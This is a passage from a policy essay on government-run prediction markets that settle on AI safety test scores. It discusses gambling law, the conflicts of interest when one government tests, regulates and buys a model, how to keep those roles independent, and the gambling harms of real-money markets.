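Britain's Gambling Act 2005 treats betting on almost any event as gambling, so a private exchange would need a license from the Gambling Commission. Scalar contracts might count as spread bets, which the financial regulator oversees. State betting has a precedent in Britain, because until 2011 the government owned the Tote, which took pooled bets on horse races. Britain's testing body, AISI, has no power to regulate developers, which removes one conflict of interest. Each European Union country makes its own gambling laws, and France and Belgium have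 acted to keep Polymarket out, so a single European market with real money would be difficult to set up. The European Commission would have a sharper conflict of interest than AISI, because its AI Office enforces the rules for developers of general-purpose models.

### One government in five roles

Suppose one government writes the attack test, settles the contract on Model M, regulates its developer, buys the model for its own staff and publishes the odds. Each role gives it a different reason to care about the score. A failure would embarrass a defense ministry that had just signed a $200 million deal for Model M, while a pass would embarrass a regulator that had just paused it. A government that wants its national industry to win might hope that domestic models pass and foreign ones fail. If testing is voluntary, as it is in the United States, the testing body depends on developers' goodwill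 and may hesitate to publish a harsh result.

Running the market also gives the government a financial interest in the test result. If b is $100,000 and traders have pushed the price from 50 to 80 cents, the government will be $138,600 better off if Model M fails than if it passes. A government would not rig a test for so little money, but traders who had bet on a pass would notice that the body that failed the model had also kept their stakes. The legal definition that covers most event contracts refers to an event "beyond the control of the parties", and the government would be both a party to these contracts and the grader of the test.

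The rules in the draft contract protect traders better than they protect the public. The testing body has to fix its methods before trading opens, so it can't easily cheat anyone who has already bet, but it can still choose an easy test. Judging by the Gray Swan results, the choice between one try and ten could decide the result before trading began. Traders would allow for an easy test, so the market would forecast the score accurately even though the score itself was misleading.

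The testing body could also withhold a bad result. Under the draft contract, a missing report cancels all trades, so the government would lose nothing by withholding it. The outside auditor who holds the sealed attacks should therefore also receive the results as soon as the graders finish, and publish the score if the testing body misses its deadline.

### Keeping the roles apart

One remedy is to run the testing body like a statistics office. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces its release dates long in advance, and people trade large sums on its figures without expecting politicians to change the schedule. Fixed dates would stop a government from holding back a bad score until after an election or a big purchase. Having career staff choose the tests under published rules would also make the body less likely to pick an easy test.

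Two events in the United States in 2025 showed the limits of this model. In August, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. A government shutdown later stopped the Bureau from collecting price data, so it never published a full consumer price index for October. A testing body would need a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and funding that continues during a shutdown.

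An outside panel could settle contracts at little cost, because a pass rate requires relatively little judgment. The panel would also reassure traders who suspected the operator of favoring itself, but it would not fix a test that was too easy, because it would only apply the rules. Paid judges become expensive when the outcome is a matter of opinion. The Policy Analysis Market was meant to cover the whole world, but it shrank to the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much to judge how unstable each country had been.

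The government could also pay a university or a private exchange to run the market. The government would then have no stake in the result, and ministers could truthfully say that they were not running a betting site. It should pay several years' subsidy in advance and let the operator keep any surplus, to keep ministers from punishing the operator for embarrassing prices. A registered exchange could start soonest, since it can list a contract in a day. A university would need a no-action letter and would have to accept low betting limits.

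The best arrangement is probably an independent body that runs tests on fixed dates, a university or other nonprofit that operates the market, and an outside panel that settles disputes. The testing body matters most, because without it the other two would only ensure that traders were paid correctly on a poor test. Even if the market failed, companies, insurers and AI forecasters could still use the test scores.

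### The gambling objection

Most prediction markets in 2026 are used mainly for gambling. Katten finds that sport and cryptocurrency make up about 86% to 87% of the largest American exchanges, while economics accounts for less than 1% of the contracts listed on major platforms. Gayed cites CFTC figures showing that customers traded about $6 billion of sports contracts through 1.55 million accounts in December 2025, or roughly $3,900 per account. These dollar figures measure trading rather than losses, and people can trade the same dollar many times.

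As a group, traders lose whatever the exchange takes in fees, unless a sponsor puts money in. Some traders also lose more than others. *Makers and Takers*, a study of Kalshi by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. Contracts on rare AI incidents would sell at such prices.

On December 3, 2026, the CFTC proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and the use of credit cards, according to Gayed. A state operator should ban all four from the first day. But a state could do more harm by making betting respectable than by anything that happens in its own market. If it paid a private exchange to host contracts on AI tests, for example, people who came to bet on Model M would see football bets on the same page.

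Supporters can reply that a public market on AI risk doesn't need large stakes. If 5,000 people could each lose at most $200 a year, their combined losses could not exceed $1 million a year. Such a low limit would answer most of the concern about addiction and debt, but it would also drive away the well-informed traders who justify the market's cost. The operator could set higher limits for people who pass a test of relevant knowledge and show that they can afford the loss, although that would look like a privilege for insiders.

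Prizes avoid the problem more completely because entrants can lose only their time. A government could start with a free contest and compare its forecasts with those of AI systems for a year or two. It could then ask the legislature for a real-money market only if the contest lacked something that money might attract.
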